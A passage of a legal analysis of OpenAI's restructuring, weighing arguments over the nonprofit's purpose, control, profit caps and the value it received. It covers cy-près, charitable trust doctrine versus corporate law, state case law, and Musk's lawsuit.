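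The 2019 valuation also doesn't show whether the nonprofit got a fair exchange in October 2025, when it traded its claim to profits above the caps for ordinary shares. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* argues that removing the caps takes assets from the nonprofit, and that whoever gains must pay full market value for them. The blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* estimates the loss at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

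A simplified calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Assume that the caps total exactly $250 billion, and ignore everything else the nonprofit held.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $300 billion | $50 billion | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

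The old claim becomes better than the shares once total payouts exceed about $338 billion. This threshold is a simplification, because later investments had their own large caps (Microsoft's 2023 investment alone carried rights to as much as $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025), and the nonprofit also had a separate capped stake and later received a warrant. The shares also have value now, while the old claim might have paid nothing for decades. Whether the nonprofit got a fair price therefore depends on how likely enormous profits were, and OpenAI had predicted them in 2019.

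John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, defended the nonprofit's smaller share. TechYes' *John Coates, OpenAI's expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026) paraphrases him as saying he would rather have 30% of $200 billion than a much larger share of something much smaller. That is a good reason to let investors in, but it doesn't show that the nonprofit received enough for what it gave up in 2025.

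In May 2026 the jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint about the nonprofit structure.

### The plan of December 2024

The letter defends only the plan of May 2025. It says it is "just not true" that OpenAI was proposing to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. But the petitioners made that claim on 9 April, when the December plan was still OpenAI's public position. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article by the journalist who obtained the letter, points out that the petitioners had described the December plan accurately.

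Much of the lawyers' reasoning would count against OpenAI's December plan, which would have given control to the PBC's own board. They defend the 2019 company on the ground that the nonprofit controlled it, and they cite Mozilla as a charity that uses a business "while retaining control over the charitable mission". They also dismiss Musk's February 2025 offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit as irrelevant, because the restructuring involved no change of control. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have had to consider what its control was worth.

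OpenAI gave a different defense when it announced that plan. It wrote that the existing structure did not let the nonprofit's board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, and made it hard for the nonprofit to do more than control the company. Under the plan, the PBC would build AGI, and the nonprofit would hold shares worth many times what donors had given and turn to health care, education and science. OpenAI added that it had come to see the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system".

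This argument is serious if OpenAI's purpose is to benefit humanity in general, because a charity with tens of billions of dollars to spend on medicine and schools might do more good than one that only supervises a company. But OpenAI's stated purpose concerns artificial intelligence, and a grant to a hospital may have nothing to do with AI. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* describes the nonprofit in this plan as focused on philanthropy "with no explicit connection to AI safety or security".

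Suppose the trustees of the Mill Street clinic sold it for shares in a company that promised to treat the uninsured, and spent the dividends on scholarships. The company might keep its promise, but the trust would no longer treat anyone or be able to make the company do so. The trustees would need cy-près, and they would probably lose if the clinic was still busy. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, had a similar worry that a well-funded nonprofit would make it easier for the PBC to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

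OpenAI may have had reasons besides its need for capital to end the nonprofit's control. According to FindLaw's text of the January 2026 order, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. One objective of the plans was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk", which probably refers to the tax rules against using a charity to enrich private people. That would be a weak ground for deviation, because OpenAI would have to show that the nonprofit's control obstructed the charitable purpose.

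By May 2025 OpenAI had restored the nonprofit's control and tied its philanthropy more closely to AI. In a letter to employees, published with the new plan, Altman wrote that the nonprofit would concentrate on "using AI to enable the highest-leverage outcomes for people". Both changes make it easier to argue that OpenAI changed only its means.

### Why the same mission statement can hide a different purpose

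At the end of the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that OpenAI had changed its structure but continued to pursue its mission (Axios, *Musk lawyers accuse OpenAI of deception in close of mega-trial*, 2026). Even if that is true, OpenAI's purpose may have changed.

The wording of OpenAI's purpose did change. In an October 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) quoted both versions of its certificate of incorporation. The specific purpose in 2015 was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". In April 2020, a year after creating the capped-profit company, OpenAI replaced this with ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The 2015 text also committed the corporation to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and the 2020 text replaced "open source" with "distribute". In their letter,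 the lawyers describe the founding mission by quoting the OpenAI Charter, whose wording matches the 2020 certificate. But in the Barnes case, Judge Ott looked for the purpose in the foundation's own charter, and the equivalent of that charter for OpenAI is the 2015 certificate.

OpenAI says that it "rephrased" its mission and that the new words serve the same goal. The older text partly supports this, since a charity set up to "provide funding" for research does not have to do the research itself. The older language on open source is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's claim, although the words "when applicable" gave it broad discretion.

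The current mission statement is also so broad that OpenAI could have sold the whole business to Microsoft, spent the money on AI tools for hospitals and kept the statement word for word. If "benefits all of humanity" is the entire purpose, almost any restructuring changes only the means, and an attorney general has very little to enforce. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that such a broad duty can bind OpenAI at all, and points to narrower commitments from its early years. The 2015 certificate states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person", and Altman said in a 2017 interview that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. OpenAI could reply that an interview is not a founding document and that the nonprofit still has no shareholders, but the business that now does the nonprofit's work does have them.

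The same mission can also carry different legal weight. It came before profit in the 2019 company, but a PBC's directors only have to balance the two. The lawyers acknowledge this in their letter and still describe the PBC as having the same mission. Suppose a new product would earn $5 billion but leave the public slightly worse off. Under the 2019 terms, that harm would be enough reason to reject it. A PBC's directors could approve it after weighing the profit against the harm, unless it raised a safety or security issue.

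The lawyers rely on the nonprofit's power to remove directors who strike the balance badly. But *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* points out that this power does not change the directors' legal duties while they are in office.

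## The case that OpenAI changed its purpose

Most of OpenAI's critics accept how it words its mission, but they dispute that a nonprofit that gives up its company, or stops putting the mission first, is still pursuing that mission. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz of UCLA School of Law made this argument in terms of cy-près in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), published seven weeks after OpenAI announced the December plan.

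### The December plan under cy-près

Chan Loui and Horwitz rely on the certificate as OpenAI amended it in 2020, which states that the nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". Under the December plan, the company that did this research would lose its duty to advance that purpose, and the nonprofit would turn to making grants. They conclude that OpenAI would be abandoning its purpose, which a board cannot do alone. The state attorney general takes part, and a court typically has to approve the change.

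The court would first ask whether the old purpose had failed. The paper quickly rules out illegality and impossibility, and describes a finding of waste as unlikely because OpenAI was complaining that it had too little money. That leaves impracticability, and the paper expresses doubt that investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints would persuade a court. OpenAI's position would be even weaker if Delaware's § 3541 applied, because that statute does not include impracticability.

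Even with a legal ground for changing its purpose, OpenAI would need a substitute "as near as possible" to the old one, or at least one that approximates it. Chan Loui and Horwitz write that grants for health, education and science could do a lot of good but have little to do with AGI. This is probably their strongest point, though OpenAI could reply that its certificate allows the nonprofit to support the distribution of AI's "associated benefits", along with "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives". A grant to put AI tutors in schools might already fit those words, but a grant for a new cancer ward would not. OpenAI's announcement named sectors and did not rule out either kind of grant.

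### How closely the purpose depends on control

Chan Loui takes OpenAI's position to be that the plan would change only the nonprofit's activities, because the nonprofit would still benefit humanity by spending its share of the company's profits. She concedes that this argument is plausible for a charity with a general purpose. For example, a foundation that exists to improve life in a town could sell the local bus company it owns and pay for parks, and it would still be improving life in the town.

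She thinks OpenAI's nonprofit is different because its purpose is "uniquely and very specifically tied" to controlling the for-profit. Her main evidence is that the nonprofit spends most of its effort overseeing how the for-profit develops AGI. But the purpose clause mentions neither control nor a subsidiary, and the nonprofit had no for-profit to control for its first three years. A charity's main activities are also weak evidence of its purpose, since they are usually a means of achieving it.

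The word "ensure" supports her argument better. A grant-maker can encourage a company to develop AGI well, but it needs some power over the company to ensure that outcome. On this reading, the nonprofit cannot achieve its purpose without control. The argument is limited, though, because the nonprofit never had power over Google or OpenAI's other competitors, so it could never fully ensure how AGI turned out.

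Chan Loui and Horwitz do not treat control as indispensable. In Bloomberg Law, they would let the nonprofit stop being the parent company on three conditions:

- It receives fair market value for its assets, including compensation for losing control and a share of the enormous value OpenAI expects to create. It also needs enough cash to operate.
- More than half of its directors have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners.
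- Its new work includes monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies, OpenAI's for-profit among them.

The condition about directors is stricter than OpenAI's 2019 rule, which covered only financial stakes in the for-profit itself. The condition about new work matters most for the argument about purpose, because a watchdog for AI companies would be much closer to the original purpose than a health foundation. But the authors think that OpenAI probably has no ground for cy-près. Their conditions describe an acceptable separation without explaining how OpenAI could get permission for one.

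### Control as a safeguard that no price can replace

Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter of 17 April 2025 to both attorneys general, went further and argued that no sale price could make up for the loss of control. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart.

The signatories distinguish building AGI from making sure that it goes well. They quote OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". The OpenAI Charter makes the same distinction. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first. Keeping this promise could cost OpenAI's investors a fortune, so directors with duties to investors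 would have a reason to break it. The nonprofit's directors owe their duty to the public, and the attorneys general can enforce that duty. The signatories conclude that the nonprofit needs control so that the mission prevails when it conflicts with profit.

The signatories also cite OpenAI's own statements. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission. He listed the nonprofit's control, the directors' duty to the mission, a majority-independent board, the caps on profits and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. The December plan put all of these in doubt. They asked the attorneys general to find out what had changed between Altman's testimony and September 2024.

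These statements may count for less in court than in public. The signatories note that Delaware courts follow the plain meaning of a certificate and consider outside evidence only if the wording is ambiguous. They believe the plain wording supports them, and it does rank the public's benefit above private gain. But the purpose clause does not mention control, so a Delaware court might have to find it ambiguous before Altman's testimony could help them. California courts consider outside evidence more readily.

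The signatories rely mainly on a special duty, recognized by Delaware's Supreme Court in *Oberly v. Kirby*, that requires a charity's directors to advance its goals. They argue that giving up control would breach this duty because it would threaten the nonprofit's purpose. This argument works even if control is only a means to the purpose and not part of it. Because courts allow deviation to help a charity serve its purpose better, OpenAI would have to explain how the nonprofit's loss of control helped the mission.

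The signatories argue that money could not make up for the nonprofit's loss of control, because it could not buy the same influence over AGI elsewhere. They compare the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the proceeds on other good causes. The comparison shows why a fair price does not settle the question of purpose, but it exaggerates the nonprofit's influence over AGI. The United States had one project to build an atomic bomb, whereas the signatories say elsewhere in the letter that OpenAI is not the only American organization at the frontier of AI. Control over one of several leading companies is valuable, but a rich and independent watchdog might conceivably do as much good.

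The signatories had a stronger argument when they questioned OpenAI's reasons. OpenAI had said that investors wanted a simpler capital structure. The signatories replied that this might justify dropping the caps, but that OpenAI had not explained why the nonprofit also had to lose control. The October deal later introduced ordinary shares and left the nonprofit in control, so OpenAI did not need to end that control to make the change investors had asked for.

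They also noticed that the December plan assigned no monetary value to the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. OpenAI had promised to create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history, but the nonprofit's wealth would come from an economic interest it already owned.

### The petition and the health conversions of the 1990s

The foundations, nonprofits and labor leaders who petitioned California's attorney general on 9 April 2025 date the first change of purpose to 2020, when an amendment removed the commitment to open source from OpenAI's certificate. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they call the 2019 structure "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board kept control. They consider the 2020 change significant, and argue that OpenAI could not lawfully use assets donated before the amendment, or products developed with those assets,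 for the new mission.

They cite *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), in which a corporation that had run a hospital for many years wanted to spend its assets on medical clinics. A California appellate court refused and wrote that "the issue is not the desirability of the new use". Since hospitals and clinics both treat the sick, the case suggests that California courts can read a charity's purpose quite narrowly. It would have been a good precedent against the December plan's grants for health and education.

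The case helps the petitioners less with open source, because the 2015 wording gave OpenAI broad discretion. They also accept that there are meaningful arguments on both sides of the open-source debate. They put more weight on timing, inferring a profit motive because the amendment came shortly after OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft began. A profit motive might show that the directors breached their duties, but it does not show that the purpose changed, because whether the amendment changed the purpose does not depend on why OpenAI made it.

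The petitioners also offered the attorney general a model to follow. When nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, California's regulators demanded a full and fair valuation of the charitable assets, which were worth billions of dollars, and directed the money to new independent foundations. One of these was the California Wellness Foundation, whose chief executive, Richard Tate, signed the petition. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, Tate credits attorneys general who ensured that "Californians, not wealthy shareholders, would benefit".

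The petitioners wanted Bonta to do the same with OpenAI. They asked him to sue to halt the restructuring and to obtain a full account of everything the nonprofit had received, spent and developed. They said the valuation should include the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI and at least match Musk's offer of $97.4 billion. All the assets would then go to charities independent of OpenAI and able to advance its purposes.

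OpenAI's lawyers replied that the earlier actions relied on section 5914 of California's Corporations Code, a statute about health facilities. That is a fair point, and it means the actions of the 1990s are not direct precedents for an AI company. But the petitioners do not rely on section 5914. They rely on California's general rule that a charity must use its assets for its declared purposes, and on the attorney general's general power to enforce that rule, so they could be right even though no statute like section 5914 covers OpenAI.

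The comparison is also limited because California's regulators let the health providers become ordinary businesses. They made sure that charities got the money, but the charities did not keep control. One petitioner told KQED in *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the group mainly wanted a proper accounting of the assets and an independent entity at the end. So the petitioners might have accepted a separation that Not For Private Gain opposed. The petitioners' remedy makes sense given their view that the nonprofit lost control in practice in November 2023, when investors and staff forced its board to take Altman back. They saw little point in preserving control that the board could not use.

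### What the reversal of May 2025 changed

OpenAI's announcement of 5 May 2025 weakened the simplest argument that it was changing its purpose. A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) noted "with appreciation" that OpenAI had abandoned any plan it might have had to change the nonprofit's charitable purpose. The nonprofit would no longer give up its oversight of AGI to become a foundation for hospitals and schools. The group now argued that the mission would keep its wording but lose its legal priority.

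The capped-profit company's operating agreement had put the mission first, which a PBC's directors do not have to do by default. The group argued that the nonprofit's power to replace directors would not solve this problem. If the nonprofit fired directors for putting profit ahead of the mission, their successors would have the same legal duty and face the same facts, and might have to make the same choice even if they expected to be fired too.

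The group also quoted a Delaware Supreme Court decision to argue that a majority of the votes does not by itself give a stockholder active control. Stockholders can elect directors and vote on some major transactions, whereas the nonprofit had managed the capped-profit company through an entity it wholly owned. If the nonprofit had less control, the attorneys general would be less able to supervise the company, because they can do so only through their authority over the nonprofit.

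The group proposed a solution that would have let OpenAI simplify its capital structure. The PBC's certificate would state that its directors owed their main duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of stockholders. OpenAI would also either give the nonprofit powers at least as strong as those in the old operating agreement or create another independent way to enforce that duty.

### Which objections the October deal met

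In October, OpenAI adopted part of that solution by putting the mission first on safety and security questions. In its November statement, Not For Private Gain judged the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but much better than the December plan. The table sorts the group's main objections to that plan by how far the deal met them.

| Objection to the December plan | Terms of October 2025 | Did the deal meet it? |
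|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit would have no control over the company | It appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release | Partly |
| The mission would no longer come before profit | The mission comes first on safety and security only | Partly |
| The attorneys general would lose their oversight of the company | They can supervise how the nonprofit uses its powers, and OpenAI has accepted 20 conditions | Mostly |
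| OpenAI had not promised a majority-independent board | The PBC must have one, although its board decides who is independent | Mostly |
| OpenAI might drop its promise to stop and assist another project | The PBC has adopted the Charter, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation | Mostly |
| The nonprofit would turn to grants unconnected with AI safety | It plans to fund health and technical work on AI resilience | Partly |
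| The nonprofit would lose its claim to profits above the caps | It has 26% of the shares and a warrant for more | No |
| The nonprofit would not govern AGI | It has no right to do so beyond the powers listed above | No |

The Foundation still plans to make health grants, and has committed $25 billion to two areas, one of which is health and curing diseases. Chan Loui and Horwitz thought grants for health care were too far from the purpose. The grants are easier to defend now because the nonprofit makes them in addition to overseeing the company. Taylor wrote that both the business and the Foundation would advance the mission. A strict reading of the certificate might still exclude health grants unrelated to AI.

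On matters other than safety and security, the PBC's directors may still weigh the mission against profit, and Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example. If a state proposed to tax AI companies and spend the money on people who had lost their jobs to AI, the directors could consider the cost to stockholders when deciding whether to oppose the tax.

The nonprofit's loss of the right to govern AGI comes closest to a change of purpose. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. The October deal removed both protections. The group saw OpenAI's "commercial goals elevated from means to end", because OpenAI had created its for-profit only to pay for AGI that the nonprofit would govern. OpenAI could answer that the Safety and Security Committee can still stop a dangerous release,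 but the committee might have no grounds to intervene if a safe AGI mostly benefited the rich.

The group also doubted that the nonprofit would use its remaining powers independently. In November 2025, all but one of the nonprofit's directors were also directors of the PBC, so they would have to overrule themselves. The warrant may add to the problem, because its tenfold condition gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favor speed when caution might be better for the public.

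The loss of the profit caps remains the largest financial objection. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* described the deal as a relative win on governance but an enormous loss on the caps, which might eventually have brought the nonprofit trillions of dollars. Critics can also argue that the caps were more than a financing term, because in 2019 OpenAI presented them as a first step toward ensuring that most of the value it created would benefit everyone, which is close to its mission.

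*Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, which the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen sent in September 2025, suggests a minimum price for removing the caps. The attorneys general would estimate what OpenAI would be worth with the caps and subtract that from its $500 billion valuation. The nonprofit would be owed at least the difference, which could be more than the $100 billion stake that OpenAI was then offering. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would be worth with the caps, but the method does try to measure how much of the valuation came from removing limits that protected the nonprofit.

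Public Citizen rejected the revised plan. It argued that the nonprofit had done little more than approve the company's decisions since November 2023, and that giving it a large stake as well as control would make the company accountable to almost nobody else. It asked the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets to independent charities. Failing that, it asked them to send the payment for the caps to such charities.

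In May 2026 a coalition that includes some of the April petitioners asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the company sells shares to the public, and a review of whether the Foundation's governance protects against conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Not For Private Gain (2026) still called the restructuring "a major loss for the public" that September, but by then it was mainly asking whether the nonprofit was using the safety powers it had kept.

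## Whether charitable trust rules bind a nonprofit corporation

A charitable trust needs a court's permission to change its purpose. OpenAI, Inc. is a nonprofit corporation, and many lawyers think the board of such a corporation can change its purpose by amending the certificate of incorporation, then spend almost everything the corporation owns on the new purpose. If they are right, neither equitable deviation nor cy-près applies by default, and the December 2024 plan could have lawfully changed OpenAI's purpose as long as the new purpose was charitable and the directors met their other duties.

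### The corporate-law position

*Let Charitable Directors Direct* (Katz, 2005) defends this position. Katz, then a law professor at Indiana University, begins with what nonprofit statutes allow. The directors of a business need their shareholders' approval to change its charter fundamentally. Most charitable corporations, like OpenAI, Inc., have no shareholders, so a majority of the directors can usually make the change alone. The Revised Model Nonprofit Corporation Act of 1987, a model statute for the states, does not bar amendments to a charity's purposes or reserve its general funds for the original purposes. Katz sees "no intrinsic limit on the board's ability to alter the corporation's charitable purposes" in states that take this approach.

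Restricted gifts are an exception. A donor who gives a hospital money for research on one disease creates a trust, or something that works like one, and the hospital must use the money for that research even if it later changes its purposes. But the board can redirect unrestricted gifts, fees and other general funds.

A 2003 draft from the American Law Institute, which Brody helped write, took the same view. Under the draft, a charitable corporation could adopt another charitable purpose by amending its articles, without first finding that the old purpose had failed. It could also spend its existing unrestricted money on the new purpose.

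Katz argues for this approach mostly on economic grounds. Some donors want a charity to follow their instructions forever, and they can set up a trust, which courts should enforce strictly. Others expect future directors to know better than they do what is worth funding, and a corporation suits them better. If courts applied trust rules to corporations, donors who prefer corporations would have to pay lawyers to recreate the freedom they had lost, and some would give less. Donors who want control would gain little, because they can already use a trust. A founder who likes the corporate form but distrusts future boards can write protections into the articles, such as requiring a supermajority vote or an outsider's consent for any change of purpose.

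This argument assumes that people know what they are choosing, and Katz concedes that many don't. Someone who gives to an animal shelter probably doesn't know that a future board might turn it into an institute for experiments on live animals. Katz would still leave the decision to the board, partly because donors react against a charity that surprises them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American Red Cross planned to spend some of a relief fund on other purposes. Most donors had not restricted their gifts, but the public was furious, and the Red Cross rewrote its appeals. In a poll a year later, 29% of Americans said the episode had made them less likely to give to any charity.

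Public anger can discipline a charity that needs new donations every year. OpenAI has relied mainly on investors since 2019, so angry donors could do it little harm. But its founders and early backers were the informed philanthropists Katz has in mind, and they could have chosen a trust or required an outsider's consent before the board changed the purpose. The 2015 certificate does dedicate OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to its purposes, but a court would have to decide whether that meant the purposes stated in 2015 or those in the certificate as later amended.

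### The reply that old assets keep their old purpose

Opponents of this position usually accept that a board can amend a charity's purposes, but they argue that the amendment governs only assets the charity receives afterwards, and that earlier assets stay bound to the purposes for which people gave them. Katz calls this the charitable trust doctrine. A court may identify the old purpose from the charity's articles, as well as its operations, its statements to the tax authorities and its promises when soliciting donations. The charity could redirect the old assets only if that purpose had failed, as under cy-près.

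Some supporters would extend the doctrine to money the charity earned. They argue that donations were the "base capital" that made the earnings possible, and that nobody can now separate the two.

Suppose the Mill Street clinic is a nonprofit corporation whose board amends its purpose from treating uninsured people to funding scholarships. The three positions would treat the clinic's money as follows.

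| The clinic's money | Corporate-law position | Charitable trust doctrine | Broadest version of that doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million that a donor gave for dental care only | Dental care | Dental care | Dental care |
| $5 million in unrestricted gifts from before the amendment | Scholarships | Treating the uninsured | Treating the uninsured |
| $4 million in fees earned before the amendment | Scholarships | Scholarships | Treating the uninsured |
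| Unrestricted gifts after the amendment | Scholarships | Scholarships | Scholarships |

The choice between the last two columns matters a great deal for OpenAI, because donors gave the nonprofit about $137 million in cash, while its shares in the company were worth about $130 billion in October 2025. The April 2025 petitioners needed something like the broadest version, because they argued that the purposes of 2015 still bound products developed with early donations. They have a reasonable case for including the shares. The nonprofit received its first stake in exchange for technology that donations had paid for, so the stake is closer to a replacement for donated property than to a clinic's fees. But later investors paid for most of the growth, and it would be odd if $137 million in gifts determined the use of shares worth nearly a thousand times as much.

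### How courts have ruled

New York's highest court heard a case in which a foundation's trustees had relied on an amendment alone. Joseph Knapp set up the foundation in 1923 to help employees of his printing companies and their families. By the 1980s almost nobody applied, and the foundation had to pay federal tax because of its focus on employees. Its trustees decided to dissolve it and move the money to a tax-exempt Knapp foundation in North Carolina, which they also ran and which gave only to other charities. In 1983 they amended the certificate to allow this. The attorney general did not object, a judge approved the amendment, and the trustees transferred $700,000, leaving $211,000 behind.

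A company that claimed to be a successor to one of Knapp's firms sued with two of its employees and lost in the lower courts. Meyer revived the case in *Alco Gravure, Inc. v. Knapp Foundation*. He reasoned that letting trustees redirect the fund by amendment would "short-circuit completely the limitations" in New York's nonprofit statute, which requires a judge to apply a test similar to cy-près. He did not decide whether redirecting the fund would pass that test.

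*Alco Gravure* is the critics' clearest example of a court refusing to let a corporation avoid cy-près by amending its charter. The court did so even though the attorney general had not objected. But the ruling rests on a New York statute that does not govern OpenAI. The foundation also accepted that Knapp had given his money only for the purposes in its charter, whereas OpenAI denies that its donors attached any such limit.

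A New York trial court went further in 1999, when the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital wanted to sell its main building and use the money mostly for clinics in poor neighborhoods. Katz reports that the court refused to approve the sale because the directors had a duty to preserve the original mission and could turn away from it only as "a carefully chosen option of last resort". That standard is close to the cy-près requirement that the old purpose has failed, even though no trust was involved.

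In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), Massachusetts's highest court recognized that the board of a hospital corporation could amend its articles to change its mission. Because the state's statute set no limit on amendments, the new purpose did not have to further the hospital's "dominant charitable purpose". But the court added that directors who amend the articles cannot simply devote money the charity already holds to purposes that are unlike the old ones or contradict them. Katz classes both of these broader comments as dicta, meaning that the court did not need them to decide the case. Under the Hahnemann approach, OpenAI's amendment of 2020 would probably be safe, since both versions of its purpose concern AI for the public's benefit. Using existing assets for an unrelated purpose, such as building a cancer ward, would be much harder to defend.

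California's courts have been the most willing to treat a corporation's property as if it were held in trust. In *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), the state's Supreme Court held that a corporation organized for a specific charitable purpose creates "a charitable trust for the declared corporate purposes" when it accepts assets. Under this rule, the corporation's articles restrict how it may use a gift even if the donor writes no restriction.

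In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), some of the college's trustees sued to stop the majority from turning a school of osteopathy into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court let the suit proceed, deciding only that the trustees were entitled to bring it. But the court also wrote that a charity does not fulfill its trust "merely by applying the assets in the public interest". The dissenting trustees could object even though a good medical school would also have served the public.

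*Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), which the April petitioners cited, applied the same idea to a hospital corporation that wanted to run clinics instead of a hospital. The appellate court refused to allow the change because the corporation's assets were held in trust. To identify the trust's purpose, the court considered how the corporation had operated and how it had described itself to others. That method would be awkward for OpenAI, which often described itself as a nonprofit research lab.

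These decisions may have less authority than they appear to. Katz cites two law professors, Thomas Greaney and Kathleen Boozang, who question whether California's older cases on unrestricted gifts still apply under modern nonprofit statutes.

The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which arose from a family's fight over control of its foundation and a transaction in the foundation's stock. The state's Supreme Court assumed that people who set up charities know that trusts and corporations follow different rules and choose accordingly. Founders who use a corporation invoke "the far more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law". This reasoning is close to Katz's argument, and *Oberly* is the best authority OpenAI has, but the case was not about amending a charity's purposes. Not For Private Gain also cites *Oberly*, for the special duty of a charity's directors to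 advance its goals. A Delaware court could apply both principles by letting a board amend the certificate while asking whether the directors had a good reason.

### The Restatement of 2021

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, published in 2021, was the Institute's first attempt to restate the law of charities as a whole. It has a chapter on changes to purposes and organization, and it aims as far as possible at "a single law for charities", whether they are trusts, corporations or something else. This aim conflicts with Katz's main recommendation to keep trusts and corporations different so that donors have a real choice.

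A single law for charitable trusts and nonprofit corporations would not have to be trust law, however. Brody observed in 2004 that the rules for the two forms were already converging. Courts increasingly judged trustees by the looser corporate standard of care, but they applied trust doctrine to restricted gifts whichever form the charity took. Jill Horwitz, the Restatement's lead reporter, later argued in an article written with Chan Loui that OpenAI's board could not abandon the nonprofit's purpose on its own. Her view deserves weight, but neither the article nor the Restatement binds a court in Delaware or California.

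### Which state's law would govern OpenAI

The choice between Delaware and California law matters because organizing a charity as a corporation rather than a trust may change the rules a great deal in Delaware but matters less in California. Delaware's strict cy-près statute, § 3541, apparently doesn't apply to corporations, since its text concerns trusts, and *Oberly* suggests that courts will give the board considerable freedom. Under *Pacific Home* and *Queen of Angels*, California law binds a corporation's assets to its declared purposes anyway.

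American courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, such as who can amend its certificate and what duties its directors owe it. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, but California has a separate interest in the charitable assets that OpenAI holds there. Most likely, Delaware law would decide whether the 2020 amendment was valid, and California law might decide whether OpenAI could use assets it acquired before the amendment for the amended purpose.

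No court appears to have decided this for OpenAI. The federal judge in Musk's case applied California trust law, but OpenAI also relied on California law in its arguments about donors' rights, so her rulings offer little guidance on a dispute over the certificate. A cautious board would have to satisfy the law of both states.

### Who can sue

The attorneys general of both states can act against OpenAI. Anyone else needs a special connection to the charity to sue. In *Alco Gravure* the employees qualified because they belonged to a small, clearly defined group with first claim on the money. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, so they do not form a small, defined group.

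In *Holt*, the court allowed a charity's own trustees to sue because they are few in number and have a duty to manage its affairs. Later California decisions also allowed donors to sue, as does the Restatement (Third) of Trusts. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery with conditions attached, and the court let the donor sue over UCLA's alleged failure to meet them.

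California also allows a private person to sue with the attorney general's authority, as a "relator". Relator status would have helped Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, because a state statute on self-dealing by directors lets relators sue, as well as current directors, officers and members. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former director who joined his suit, asked Attorney General Bonta for this status. They also asked him to join the suit as a plaintiff, and named him as a defendant when he did not respond. By March 2025, Bonta had not answered the relator request. Musk was never able to sue in the state's name and went to trial as a donor.

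### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for its office rent. He sued in August 2024. His main claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and Brockman breached it by turning OpenAI into a closed-source business.

Musk's theory was narrower than the one behind *Queen of Angels*. He relied on what he and the founders had told each other about his gifts, not on a rule that a charity's certificate binds all of the charity's assets. OpenAI could have defeated his theory and still faced an attorney general who relied on the certificate.

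In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on Musk's request to block any conversion while the case continued. No contract or gift agreement set out terms for his donations, so he offered emails as evidence. In one from 2015, Altman described a nonprofit "for the good of the world" and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until its founders committed firmly to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit.

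The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the existence of a trust a "toss-up" in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) and refused the injunction. But the judge added that if a trust did exist, protecting it would be in the public interest and fairness would favor Musk. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes irreparable harm, and offered an early trial on that claim.

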